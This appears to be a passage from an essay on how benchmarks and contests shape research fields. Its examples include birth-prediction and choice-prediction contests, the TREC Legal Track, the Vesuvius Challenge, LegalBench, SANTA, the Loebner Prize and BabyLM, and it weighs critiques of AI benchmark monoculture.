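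Sivak and colleagues designed a contest in the Netherlands, PreFer, that could distinguish between some of these explanations. Entrants used information up to 2020 to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that 147 people in 41 teams submitted 69 models based on a detailed survey of about 1,400 people. Twelve teams then worked with government records on the whole target population of about 6 million. This time people from the host discipline competed too, with demographers and sociologists taking part alongside data and computer scientists.

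The score, F1, combines precision (what percentage of the people predicted to have a child did so) and recall (what percentage of the people who had a child were predicted to).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Survey | Government records |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on age, partner, education and similar facts | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Regression on stated plans to have children | 0.64 | not available |
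| Best entry | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The model based on government records stopped improving much after about 100,000 people, so sample size was not the main problem. On a shared group of test cases, it did worse than the best survey model. A language model and another neural network, both adapted to people's life histories, did slightly worse than an older method based on decision trees. AI models have improved since the contest began in 2024, but a better model still couldn't infer people's intentions from records that don't contain them.

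Of the survey models, 62% failed to beat a regression that used only people's answers about whether and when they planned to have children. Demographers had long thought such intentions important, and now they know roughly how much predictive power a good question about them has compared with thousands of other variables.

To estimate the role of chance, Sivak and colleagues simulated people whose age, relationship status and plans were known exactly, but whose conceptions, miscarriages and contraceptive failures were partly random. The ceiling in the table is the score of a model that knows everything about these people except how the random events turn out. This estimate is rough, because couples also separate or change their minds unexpectedly, which would lower the ceiling, and medical data might predict some of the differences in fertility that the simulation treats as luck, which would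 raise it. But it gives the next entrants a better target than a perfect score.

### Theories of choice against machine learning

Psychologists and economists have run a series of contests on how people choose between gambles, such as a certain $3 or an 80% chance of $4. In the first, described in 2010, Ido Erev, Eyal Ert, Alvin Roth and colleagues published the results of one set of experiments along with several baseline models, and challenged other researchers to predict the results of a second set that used new gambles drawn in the same way. The score was the squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people choosing each option, and lower scores were better. A model that predicted 60% when the answer was 70% would score 0.1², or 0.01.

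Fourteen teams entered the contest, and the winners became co-authors. When people read a description of the odds, a version of prospect theory, in which people give too much weight to rare outcomes, predicted their choices best. When people had to learn the odds by trying the options, the best models assumed that they relied on a handful of past results. Relying on so few results gives rare outcomes too little weight, since someone who remembers five results has a 77% chance of remembering no instance of an event that happens one time in 20. The contest helped establish that the two situations need different predictions, which a single combined score could have obscured.

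Entrants in a larger contest in 2015 had to cover both situations with one model. The organisers supplied data on 90 choice problems and a baseline model of their own, BEAST, then tested entries on 60 new problems. BEAST assumes that people estimate each option's average payoff and then mentally sample a few outcomes, sometimes in a biased way. The winning entry was a small modification of BEAST. Ori Plonsky, Erev and colleagues later found that standard machine learning methods did reasonably well on these data only when their inputs included psychological ideas.

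The winner of the next contest, in 2018, combined the two approaches. It fed BEAST's prediction and other psychological features into a machine learning program that learned when to correct that prediction. The winning team included psychologists and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Theory-based entries had still done well, though now with the help of machine learning.

The contests had very little data, but theory also appears to help when there is much more. Several members of the 2018 team later collected choices on around 10,000 problems, enough to train neural networks that beat many classic theories. Plonsky and colleagues found that combining BEAST with machine learning still predicted better than neural networks on large datasets. However, the same organisers chose the kinds of gamble and wrote the baseline, which may have favoured the behaviour BEAST was built to explain.

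The team's later work is also some of the better evidence that these contests keep people working on a problem, since its members kept studying the same one for years. But some of them already worked on human decision-making, so it's unclear how many the contest recruited.

### What newcomers did, and what each field kept

| | Newcomers' role | Main cost of entry | Credit | What the host field kept |
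|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's tournaments | Solvers, and item writers for one another | Writing a program, which could be five lines long | Name and rank in the report | A shared game and a stock of strategies |
| Fragile Families | Solvers | Applying for the data and preparing thousands of variables | Co-authorship | A measured limit on prediction |
| PreFer | Solvers | Preparing the survey; selection and secure access for the records | Co-authorship | A value for stated intentions, and an estimated ceiling |
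| Choice prediction | Solvers | Writing a model to predict choices, with baselines supplied | Co-authorship for winners | Models that combine theory and machine learning |

In all four cases the hosts decided what to measure. Anyone who disliked the rules of Axelrod's tournament could easily change them and run another, and many people did. Someone who thought the Fragile Families Challenge had chosen the wrong outcomes could write a critical paper but couldn't easily collect fifteen years of new data. Organisers who want outsiders to act as definers can set a task that outsiders could easily redesign and run themselves, without waiting to be asked.

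The contests also differed in what researchers from other disciplines could use in their own work. A biologist could use the prisoner's dilemma to study animals, and a computer scientist could use BEAST to improve a model of human choices. A data scientist who entered the Fragile Families Challenge got experience with difficult data and credit on a well-known paper, but no method that worked much better than regression. Sociologists had more reason than the data scientists to keep working on the problem, because the poor predictions were a problem for sociologists' own theories.

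## Letting a profession set the standard: law, literary study and papyrology

In law, literary study and papyrology (the study of ancient writing on papyrus), a trained person often has to decide what the right answer is. Entrants in a contest to predict births, by contrast, can't argue much about the answers, because anyone can tell whether a family had a child in a given year. Benchmarks in the three professional fields therefore need members of the profession to do more than solve problems. Lawyers and papyrologists have judged entries, lawyers have written test items, and literary scholars have competed to define what a computer should look for.

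### Lawyers as judges: the TREC Legal Track

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. In 2002, during the government's case against the tobacco companies, the US National Archives received a demand with 1,726 paragraphs and had about 20 million White House emails to search. Keyword searches picked out roughly 1% of the emails, which 25 archivists and lawyers then read (Baron 2007, *The TREC Legal Track*). Jason Baron, the agency's director of litigation, wanted to know whether other search methods would have worked better, but found little research on this.

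He took the problem to TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, NIST's yearly series of shared tasks on searching text. He and two computer scientists, Douglas Oard and David Lewis, designed a task on e-discovery, the search for electronic evidence, so a lawyer helped define the task from the beginning.

The organisers of the first round, in 2006, used nearly seven million documents that tobacco organisations had handed over in earlier lawsuits. Baron and four colleagues from the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, wrote five fictional complaints, including one about insider trading by tobacco executives, and drafted document requests for each. They then played opposing counsel and negotiated a keyword search for each request. One request was for documents about product logos at events in California. The "defendant" offered to search for "product placement", "logos" and "California", and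 the "plaintiff" insisted on "mascot", "symbol", words beginning with "promot" and several abbreviations of the state's name. The negotiated searches served as the baseline.

Six research teams ran their own search programs on the same requests. The organisers pooled the results, and 35 volunteers judged whether each of 32,738 documents was relevant.

The organisers could use these judgements to calculate precision (the share of the documents found that were relevant) and recall (the share of all the relevant documents that the search found). The Dutch contest on births combined the same two measures into one score.

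Suppose a collection contains 100 relevant documents, and a search returns 80 documents, 60 of them relevant. Its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%. Low precision wastes the time of the people reading the results, and low recall means the search misses relevant evidence.

Recall is much harder to measure, because it depends on all the relevant documents, including any that nobody found. The volunteers couldn't read seven million documents, so the organisers counted only the relevant ones in the pool. If the collection in the example held another 50 relevant documents that every search had missed, the true recall would be 60/150, or 40%. Baron worried that this problem would get worse as collections grew.

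Lawyers had long relied on keywords, but the keyword searches that both sides negotiated found, on average, only 57% of the known relevant documents. A research assistant who knew the collection well found another 11%, and the teams' programs found the remaining 32%. However, no single program did better overall than the keyword baseline. The programs mostly helped by finding different documents, so Baron recommended combining methods.

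### How well the judges agreed

The TREC guidelines for 2006 stated that lawyers would judge relevance, but only eight of the 35 volunteers were lawyers. Ten were law students, and the rest included paralegals, an archivist and a historian. When a second person judged a sample of about 50 documents for each request, the average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.49. It was slightly below zero for one seemingly easy request, which asked for documents from after 2001 that referred to the Federal Election Commission.

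Some of the disagreement came from the wording of the requests. A volunteer judging documents about "events" looked the word up in a dictionary and decided that it covered car races and an anti-smoking campaign. Another had a request for documents about warnings, attached to a complaint about faulty medical devices. This volunteer took it to mean warnings about the devices and found none in a tobacco archive, so the organisers had to drop the request. Volunteers were also unsure how to judge a document that fitted the literal request but had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

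Lawyers also disagree about the scope of requests in real cases, so using only qualified lawyers probably wouldn't have removed the problem. By 2008 TREC had an interactive task in which senior lawyers, called "topic authorities", decided what a request meant. Teams could question these lawyers during the task and appeal to them afterwards against a volunteer's judgment. This made the standard more consistent, but a program was now judged on how well it matched one lawyer's view of relevance.

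Volunteers who kept records judged about 25 documents an hour, which implies roughly 1,300 hours for the whole set. Baron worried all summer about finding enough volunteers, but he concluded that lawyers and law students will willingly do tedious work if they believe it advances research. Some even said they enjoyed it.

### From the track to the courts

NIST's *Overview* of the track lists growing a research community as one of its aims. Maura Grossman, who was a litigator in New York, is probably the best example of a lawyer who joined that community. TREC lists her among the track's coordinators for 2012, alongside the computer scientist Gordon Cormack. She later became a research professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo, where Cormack taught. Organisers hope for moves like hers, though one career doesn't show that the track recruited the legal profession.

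Grossman and Cormack also brought the track's results to the courts through a 2011 law review article. It used data from the 2009 round to compare human reviewers with technology-assisted review, in which people judge some of the documents and software uses their judgements to find others. The assisted reviews had higher precision and recall, but Grossman and Cormack had picked two of the most successful teams, so the comparison shows what skilled teams can do with the method. The following year Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, cited the article when he approved technology-assisted review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. In 2015 he wrote that courts would allow it whenever the side producing the documents wanted to use it.

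The cost of reading millions of emails would have pushed lawyers towards software even without the benchmark. But a judge deciding whether to allow a new method needs evidence that it works, and vendors' own tests would have been less convincing. It presumably also helped that lawyers had written the benchmark's requests and ruled on the answers.

### Papyrologists as judges: the Vesuvius Challenge

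The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 charred a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum. Opening a scroll by hand usually destroys it, and more than 600 are still closed. Brent Seales, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, spent about twenty years working out how to X-ray a scroll and flatten its layers on a computer. In 2023 he and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross started the Vesuvius Challenge, which offered prizes for reading the scans.

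To win the Vesuvius Challenge's 2023 grand prize, a team had to recover four passages of at least 140 characters each, with no more than 15% of the characters missing or illegible. The Challenge appointed technical experts and papyrologists to check the entries. An engineer could understand the rule and count the characters, but deciding whether a faint mark was a Greek letter took a papyrologist.

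| Date | Result | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The word "purple" | $40,000 |
| End of 2023 | About 2,000 characters in 15 partial columns | $700,000 |
| May 2025 | The title of another scroll, Philodemus's *On Vices* | $60,000 |
| June 2026 | All the surviving text of one scroll, PHerc. 1667 | None (the Challenge's own team) |
| November 2026 | First readable text from PHerc. 306B | $50,000 |

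Higher-resolution scans have since confirmed the 2023 reading. Vesuvius Challenge's *We read an entire scroll* (2026) reports that the ink is now directly visible in the X-ray data and matches the text that won the grand prize. Few professions can check their judgement so cleanly, and the legal track's volunteers could have no comparable check on whether a document was "really" relevant.

The Challenge also provides some of the strongest evidence of recruitment so far. Most members of the research team that read PHerc. 1667 first arrived as contestants, won prizes, and then took jobs on the team. They came because of the contest and were still working on the problem up to three years later. The organisers don't say how many people this was, and since they now pay them, we can't tell how many would have stayed without a salary.

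These recruits were mostly technical people, but papyrologists have taken on new work too. The University of Kentucky's *Ancient works recovered from carbonized Herculaneum scrolls* (2026) describes how a team of papyrologists led by Federica Nicolardi, of the University of Naples Federico II, helps build the machine learning models as well as interpret the text. Otherwise they seem to transcribe, edit and interpret as papyrologists always have, but with far more to read. When conservators opened part of PHerc. 1667 in the 1980s, experts gave it a readability score of zero. Now Nicolardi's team can follow its arguments across about twenty columns. The team has also found the title of another scroll, *On Gods, Book 8*, by the philosopher Philodemus. Scholars had known only the first book, and they are now asking whether other texts in the collection belong to the same series.

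There is no sign yet that the contest has brought new people into papyrology, though the field may soon need them. Seales says the project now needs experts who can read and edit the texts. The night before the June announcement, the team unwrapped about 140 columns of another scroll. But the new prizes are for technical progress. Vesuvius Challenge's *A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027* offers $1 million for unrolling another complete scroll and making it readable with at most eight hours of human input. If someone wins, papyrologists will have even more text to edit.

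More entries also mean more judging. *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years* (Henderson and Nicolardi, 2026) reports that the November prize drew 25 submissions, several for exactly the same patch of papyrus, and was unusually hard to award.

The Challenge has sensibly never made its prizes depend on what a text means. PHerc. 1667 appears to be a Stoic work on ethics, and Nicolardi says scholars would probably have called it Stoic at once if it had been found anywhere else. She is more cautious because nearly everything in this library is Epicurean. An organiser would find it very hard to turn that judgement into a prize rule.

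### Lawyers as item writers: LegalBench

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) tests how well language models reason about law. Forty people from law schools, computer science departments and companies wrote the paper. The organisers asked legal professionals to contribute tasks, either new or from their earlier research, and put together a collection of 162.

They sorted the tasks using IRAC, a scheme that American law students learn: spot the legal issue, recall the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion. They added two categories, one for interpreting texts such as contracts and one for understanding legal arguments. In a task on hearsay, for example, the model reads a short description of evidence and decides whether it is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its content is true. A lawyer can write such an item without knowing machine learning. The scheme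 also lets lawyers interpret the results in their own terms, because it separates errors such as failing to recall a rule from recalling it correctly but misapplying it.

Item writers still have to work within the benchmark's format. Most LegalBench tasks need a short answer that can be checked against an answer key, and Guha and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out questions on which reasonable lawyers differ. Much of lawyers' paid work involves such questions. The tasks also lean heavily towards American law. Stanford's HELM, a widely used suite of tests for language models, has since adopted some of them, so the contributors' work has reached many AI developers. But the tasks are public, so newer models may have trained on the answers.

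The author list is limited evidence of recruitment, in the same way as the one for the Kaggle RNA contest. It shows that many legal scholars contributed once, and several of them already worked on law and computing. Counting how many of the scholars have written another AI benchmark since 2023 would be a fairly easy way to learn more.

### Literary scholars as definers: SANTA

In the *Arabian Nights*, Scheherazade tells stories, and characters in her stories tell stories of their own. Literary scholars call these layers narrative levels. A program that could find them would help scholars study large numbers of novels, for instance by identifying which characters belong to the same fictional world and might meet.

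*A Shared Task for the Digital Humanities* (Gius, Reiter and Willand, 2019) describes SANTA, a contest in which teams competed to define narrative levels. Each team submitted annotation guidelines, which are instructions for marking where each level begins and ends. In an ordinary shared task, the organisers would have written the definition themselves, labelled some texts and invited people to write software. The SANTA organisers planned to label a large collection of texts using the best set of guidelines, and then to run a second contest for software. Literary scholars could therefore make the concept as subtle as they thought it should be, without guessing what a computer could handle.

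Gius and colleagues didn't prescribe a theory of narrative levels, because scholars don't agree on one. Gérard Genette, who introduced the term, thought a new level begins when someone inside the story starts to narrate, but later scholars have proposed other schemes. The organisers also expected a contest between theories to interest narratologists (scholars of how stories work) more than drafting instructions would.

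The call went out in October 2017, with 17 practice texts. The teams submitted their guidelines in June 2018 and then applied them to eight unseen texts, including stories by Kafka and Chekhov. Each team also annotated these texts using another team's guideline, and student assistants annotated them using every guideline, so each guideline had three sets of annotations. In September 2018 all but one of the teams met in Hamburg for three days, where each team discussed and scored the other seven guidelines.

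| Dimension | What the judges considered | Scores, each from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual coverage | How clearly the guideline explains its concept of a level and how it relates to theory | Four questions |
| Applicability | How easily experts and non-experts could use it | Two questions, plus the annotators' agreement, counted twice |
| Usefulness | Whether the annotations would help someone study one text or many | Four questions |

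A perfect guideline would score 16 in each dimension and 48 overall. To measure agreement, the organisers used a statistic called gamma:

γ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If annotators disagree 60% as much as they would by chance, gamma is 0.4. Kappa wouldn't have suited this task, because two readers can agree that a passage contains an embedded story but disagree about where it ends. Gamma counts a small difference in position as a small disagreement.

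The eight entries ranged from one page to 50, and one team withdrew after the workshop. The other seven teams had 16 members, 11 from literary studies and five from computational linguistics or language processing. Florian Barth, of Stuttgart University, won, ranking first for usefulness and second on the other two dimensions. Four literary scholars, also from Stuttgart, ranked first for conceptual coverage but second to last for applicability. Two language-processing researchers from Florida ranked last for conceptual coverage and had average scores on the other two dimensions. Adam Hammond, who teaches English literature in Toronto, submitted a simple guideline built around the test phrase "Let me tell you a story", which produced the highest agreement.

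Gius and colleagues conclude that the three dimensions cancelled out each discipline's advantages, and that a team had to compromise between the dimensions to win. The scores are consistent with this, but eight entries are too few to establish it. Gius and colleagues also acknowledge that the student annotators had almost no training, that the teams struggled to set aside their own guidelines when applying another team's, and that some judges knew too little narratology to assess the theory.

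### Whether the definers stayed

At least five of the seven teams wrote for a second volume in 2021. *Annotation Guidelines For narrative levels, time features, and subjective narration styles* (Testori, 2022) describes contributions from four of them, including a new essay on the theory of narrative levels. The fifth was a team of computational linguists from Stockholm, whose revised *Guidelines for Annotation of Narrative Structure* drop the categories for scenes and for the author. This is a high rate of return, though the promise of publication gave the teams a good reason to come back.

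Most of the literary scholars probably already worked close to computing, since several described their field as digital humanities, which combines the two. Hammond (2020), in *Annotation Guideline No. 8*, recalls hearing about SANTA at a digital humanities conference in 2017. He had run group annotation projects before and needed one for a class of 90 students. SANTA seems to have succeeded more in giving literary scholars a role that shared tasks rarely offer than in bringing in people from outside. Hammond's case also suggests that setting a task academics can use in their teaching is an easy way to attract them.

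The software contest has fared worse. The organisers planned it for the summer of 2021, but *Shared Tasks in Computational Literary Studies*, a paper by Guhr, Reiter and colleagues for a July 2022 conference, describes it as still in preparation. They had also added a track for generating artificial training texts, because annotating real ones by hand was slow and expensive. Without the software contest, nobody can say whether programmers will accept a concept that literary scholars have defined for them or quietly simplify it until their programs work.

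### The objection to ranking

Some of the literary scholars in Hamburg disliked seeing the results as numbers. Gius and colleagues report that these scholars were sceptical of the method in general, rather than unhappy with their own agreement scores. The participants who were keener on automation mostly didn't share their doubts.

Two interpretations of a novel can contradict each other and both be worth having, because each draws attention to something the other misses. Gius and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of a "right" theory hardly fits the humanities. A ranking makes the theory in last place look like a failed attempt at what the winner achieved, when its author may have been trying to do something else. If funders and students follow the ranking, the field could lose approaches it had good reasons to keep.

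The organisers' main reply, in *Phase 1* (Reiter, Gius and Willand, 2018), is that the points matched the discussion very well. Guidelines praised for their theory also scored highly for it, and the judges' scores varied little. The organisers also ranked the guidelines because they had to choose one, as annotating a large collection with more than one was too expensive. They published all seven remaining guidelines, each with a review, so that scholars with other aims could choose differently.

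The match between points and discussion is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people awarded the points and took part in the discussion. The practical reply, that a guideline is a tool, is better. People can reasonably ask which tool is best for a particular job, even if they would never rank readings of *Frankenstein*. That defence works for SANTA, but it wouldn't work for a benchmark that scored the interpretations themselves.

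One part of SANTA's scoring remains open to the objection. Gius and colleagues recognise that annotators may disagree because a text is ambiguous, even when the guideline is not at fault. But two of the 12 scores in each total measured agreement, so a guideline that let annotators record a real ambiguity could lose points for it. The organisers could have asked annotators to explain their disagreements and counted only those caused by unclear instructions. This would have taken longer, but literary scholars are good at explaining why they read a passage differently.

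## How a benchmark narrows a field, and how to notice it

The literary scholars in Hamburg worried that ranking theories would lead their field to abandon approaches it had good reason to keep. AI research has the longest record for checking whether benchmarks do this, because it has relied on them since the late 1980s. Over that period the field mostly stopped using mathematical theory to judge new work, concentrated on one family of methods and moved away from linguistics. It also made great progress, so people disagree about whether benchmarks caused the losses and how much the losses mattered.

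### The monoculture thesis

Koch and Peterson distinguish two ways for a science to judge its work. In organic evaluation, researchers gradually judge a result through peer review, citation and use, weighing accuracy against simplicity, explanatory power, cost and other qualities. In formal evaluation, a central body picks one or two qualities in advance and measures them, as in a drug trial. Most sciences use both, but they argue that AI research came to rely on formal evaluation for nearly everything. They say this produced a monoculture devoted to building ever larger neural networks.

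They interviewed 45 researchers, officials and executives, and searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences for keywords linked to five approaches to AI. The number of papers on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) began rising sharply in 2013, just after a network called AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest by more than ten percentage points. The number of papers on rival methods stayed roughly flat.

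A flat line in a fast-growing field means a shrinking share of attention, as Koch and Peterson point out, but it doesn't show that researchers abandoned the other methods. The counts also begin in 1993, six years after DARPA's first speech contest, so they include no period without benchmarks for comparison.

Before 2012, benchmarks were already dominant, yet several families of methods still took turns in fashion, which counts against the simplest version of the thesis. Koch and Peterson's explanation is that limited data and computing kept the methods about equally accurate, and that theory and peer review still had influence. Their revised version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a symbiosis between benchmarks and large networks. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which large networks were uniquely good at, and the networks were so opaque that people struggled to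 judge them any other way. This version is more persuasive because it explains why the monoculture took 25 years to appear. It also suggests that a benchmark is most likely to narrow a field when one method keeps improving as people spend more on it.

Koch and Peterson concede that benchmarks make progress visible, bring in talent quickly and have settled disputes that decades of argument had not. They think it is impossible to say whether a monoculture is better or worse than basic science at producing knowledge, and they even suggest that sociology might benefit from more benchmarks.

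### Accuracy pushes out other values

Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of a program's accuracy against its number of training examples. A method that was slightly less accurate but needed a tenth of the data would look impressive on the graph. According to Koch and Peterson, tables of accuracy scores have largely replaced these graphs, and a table would show only that the method was less accurate.

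Theory lost influence in a similar way. The leading mathematical theories of the 1990s linked a method's accuracy to qualities such as its simplicity or the amount of data and computing it needed. Large neural networks did well without satisfying these theories. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, accepting an award for older work, compared deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that sticking to methods with a good theory was like looking for lost keys under a street light when you had dropped them somewhere else.

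LeCun's reply is good if the aim is to build something that works. It is less reassuring to someone who wants to know why it works, because fewer people will work on that question in a field where hiring and promotion depend on accuracy.

### What happens to work without a winning score

Koch and Peterson report that papers came to need a record score to be accepted at the main machine learning conferences, though a record score did not guarantee acceptance. The safest choice for someone who needs a job is then to improve the current best system slightly.

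A new approach also starts at a disadvantage. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that established methods benefit from years of tuning and shared software, which a challenger has to recreate to be comparable. For example, researchers were trying neural networks for translation in 1997, but older statistical methods led the benchmarks until the mid-2010s.

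The evidence for this mechanism is mostly interviews and anecdotes, and some of the anecdotes are ambiguous. Lotfi and colleagues describe a 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, a way of producing realistic images. The paper did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it and it became one of the most cited papers in the field. That looks more like peer review working than failing. A better test would compare the acceptance rates of similar papers with and without a record benchmark score.

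### Everyone uses the same few datasets

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured one kind of narrowing directly. They looked at about 130 task communities, each made up of people working on one problem such as recognising faces, and counted how many papers used each dataset between 2015 and 2020. They summarised the results with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

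G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs of datasets) / (2 × n² × average x)

Here xᵢ is the number of papers using dataset i, and n is the number of datasets. If four datasets have 25 papers each, G is 0. If one has 85 and the others have 5 each, G is 480/800, or 0.6.

Dataset use became more concentrated over the period. Researchers kept creating datasets for their own tasks, but their colleagues tended to use well-known ones borrowed from other tasks. About 12 of some 400 institutions had created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all use. In an interview for AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Bernard Koch suggested that this may be partly because even researchers who know of a more suitable dataset may need the famous one for their paper to look legitimate.

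Koch said that the study measured a risk and didn't show harm. Benchmarks also need some concentration, because people can't compare methods they have tested on different data. The borrowing of datasets is more worrying, since a dataset made for one task may represent another badly. The small number of institutions behind the popular datasets is also worrying, because they have a large say in what everyone else studies. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) similarly criticises today's prominent benchmarks, because results on many of them are presented as progress towards general intelligence although they mostly test science and engineering, especially mathematics.

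### The Loebner Prize

A contest can also do damage when entrants find that the easiest way to raise their score has nothing to do with the contest's aim. Hugh Loebner, a New York businessman, offered $100,000 for the first program that people couldn't tell from a human in conversation, a test Alan Turing had proposed in 1950. Until someone won that prize, a smaller one would go each year to the entry that seemed most human.

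At the first contest, in Boston in 1991, judges typed messages to a mixture of programs and people. The organisers made the task easier by limiting each conversation to one topic. Joseph Weintraub chose "whimsical conversation" as the topic for the winning program, which half of the ten judges took for a person. A program that can't follow a conversation often gives irrelevant replies, but Weintraub's topic made such replies seem witty. Three judges thought a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare was a computer.

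In a 1994 article, *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued that the contest's goal was so far beyond existing technology that the yearly prize could reward only tricks. He contrasted the contest with the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, which set a goal just out of reach. An aircraft designer won that prize in 1977 by building a very light plane.

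Most language researchers ignored the Loebner Prize. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, offered $100 to anyone who could persuade Loebner to end the contest. One exception was Yorick Wilks, a well-known language researcher who worked on the 1997 winner. The contest last ran in 2019, with the main prize still unclaimed. The language models that now hold convincing conversations came from unrelated work.

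DARPA's speech tests took place in the same years as the Loebner contest and attracted laboratories from several countries without paying them. A speech group could reduce its error rate a little each year by doing research it would have been proud of anyway, while a serious group that entered the Loebner contest risked losing to a frivolous program.

### How linguists lost their place

Linguists had more to lose from benchmarks than most, because their theories had once guided much of the work on language. Kenneth Church, who helped revive statistical methods around 1990, describes the change in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011). He recalls that he and the others wanted only "a seat at the table". They started a small workshop in 1993 that grew into a major conference, and over the years most of the differences between it and the field's main conference disappeared. Two independent surveys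 of papers at the main conference show statistical work taking over, and Church writes that there is now "no longer much room for anything else".

Fred Jelinek, who led IBM's speech group, said in 1988, "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up." He was joking, but the remark shows how a shared score could change a linguist's standing. Colleagues could value a linguist's understanding of language for its own sake before there was a score, but afterwards a manager could ask how it affected the error rate.

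Church gives examples of what the field was forgetting. Many statistical systems predicted each word from only the few words before it, so they could not capture agreement between words that were far apart. In "The man who said that it would rain is arriving today", the verb "is" has to agree with "man", and a speaker can put any number of words between them. Noam Chomsky had pointed out this limitation in the 1950s. By 2011, Church says, students were graduating knowing machine translation deeply but never having heard of basic topics in linguistics, such as the patterns that recur across the world's languages.

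Benchmarks were only part of the cause. Church also mentions the sudden abundance of digital text and a collapse in AI funding that made people eager for reliable results. The linguists' methods also often did worse at the tasks. Attempts to handle unusual long-distance connections between words tended to fix a few rare cases but break common ones.

Church expected the easy gains to run out and thought linguistic theory might return in the 2010s. Instead, neural networks greatly improved both speech recognition and translation with even less explicit linguistics than before. So engineers needed linguists less than Church had thought, at least for those tasks. Linguists can still object that the field was once interested in how human language works and had mostly stopped studying it.

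Lotfi and colleagues trace AlphaFold2's design back to ideas from machine translation, and conclude that solving protein structure "required having had linguists in AI". The design does descend from those ideas, but one of the main ones, learning which words in two languages correspond, came to prominence in statistical translation at IBM, where Jelinek's group worked. This history is better evidence for keeping a community of translation specialists than for keeping linguists.

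The surveys Church cites also count papers by method, so they don't show what happened to the researchers. Some linguists may have learned statistics and stayed, while others may have moved to linguistics departments or left research. Finding out would require following individual authors, as Anderson, Jurafsky and McFarland did for speech researchers.

### BabyLM tries to bring them back

The most direct attempt to reconnect the two fields is itself a benchmark, the BabyLM challenge. Since 2023, entrants have had to train the best model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, whereas large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). The organisers hope that engineers will learn from research on children and that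 the models will suggest experiments to cognitive scientists. Several organisers hold posts in linguistics, so linguists are helping to define this benchmark, which they did not do for DARPA's speech tests.

One of the main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, compare the best models from the first three rounds with other small models:

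| Model and training data | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, 10 million words, BLiMP | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, 100 million words, BLiMP | 86% |
| GPT-2, 100 million words, BLiMP | 75% |
| Individual people, BLiMP | about 90% |
| GPT-2, 10 million words, a test of rarer constructions | 65% |

The last row matters most to linguists. Chomsky argued that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar, because they master constructions they rarely hear. The small models do badly on these constructions and hardly beat chance at forming questions. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the models haven't refuted Chomsky, contrary to what some researchers have claimed, but add that this doesn't prove him right.

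BabyLM has been less successful at bringing ideas from child development into engineering. Many entrants sorted the training text from simple to complex, since the language children hear gets more complex as they grow, but this didn't consistently help. Entrants may choose their own text. Speech addressed to children made up only about 10% of the 2024 winner's text, and the 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track used none. These choices of text were sensible ways to get a better score, but they made the models less like children.

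Entrants also based their work on the previous winner. GPT-BERT, which combines two standard ways of training a language model, won in 2024. Both 2025 winners that Bazin and colleagues discuss built on it, and the organisers gave it to the 2026 entrants as a baseline. A strong baseline helps newcomers start, but it also makes them more likely to use the same design.

The organisers have responded to some of these problems. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that entries using more computing scored higher in 2024. This favoured rich laboratories, and some models had gone over their text hundreds of times, which no child does. Since 2025, entrants have been limited to the equivalent of about ten passes. Because too few people entered, the organisers also dropped two tracks that were closer to a child's experience than reading text alone.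 One was for learning from images as well as text, where no entry had beaten the baselines, and the other was for learning by interacting with another model.

The 2024 round drew 31 submissions, which is respectable for a specialised task, but the total doesn't show how many came from linguists or cognitive scientists. The format has spread. A new track in 2026 covers English, Dutch and Chinese, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate contest with its own cognitive track. Bazin and colleagues say that BabyLM has also started a lively discussion among engineers, linguists and philosophers. Their paper is an example, since co-author Anouk Barberousse is a philosopher of science. Joining the discussion, though, isn't enough to meet the strict definition of recruitment.

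### The case for benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts nearly all the criticisms. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt agrees that benchmarks can entrench social biases, exploit the people who label the data and serve the interests of big technology companies, but thinks it undeniable that they have driven progress. The institute's research page, *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls benchmarks the only mechanism that moderates a field in which anything goes, and treats their success as a puzzle.

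Part of the explanation may be that rankings are more stable than scores. Models kept nearly the same order on the new ImageNet test set even though their accuracy fell. Hardt and Olawale Salaudeen built a dataset as large as ImageNet with very different contents, and found that well-known models ranked in the same order when trained and tested on it. If that holds generally, a field can choose good methods even with a rather poor test. The pattern holds best where the answers are clear, as with photographs of objects.

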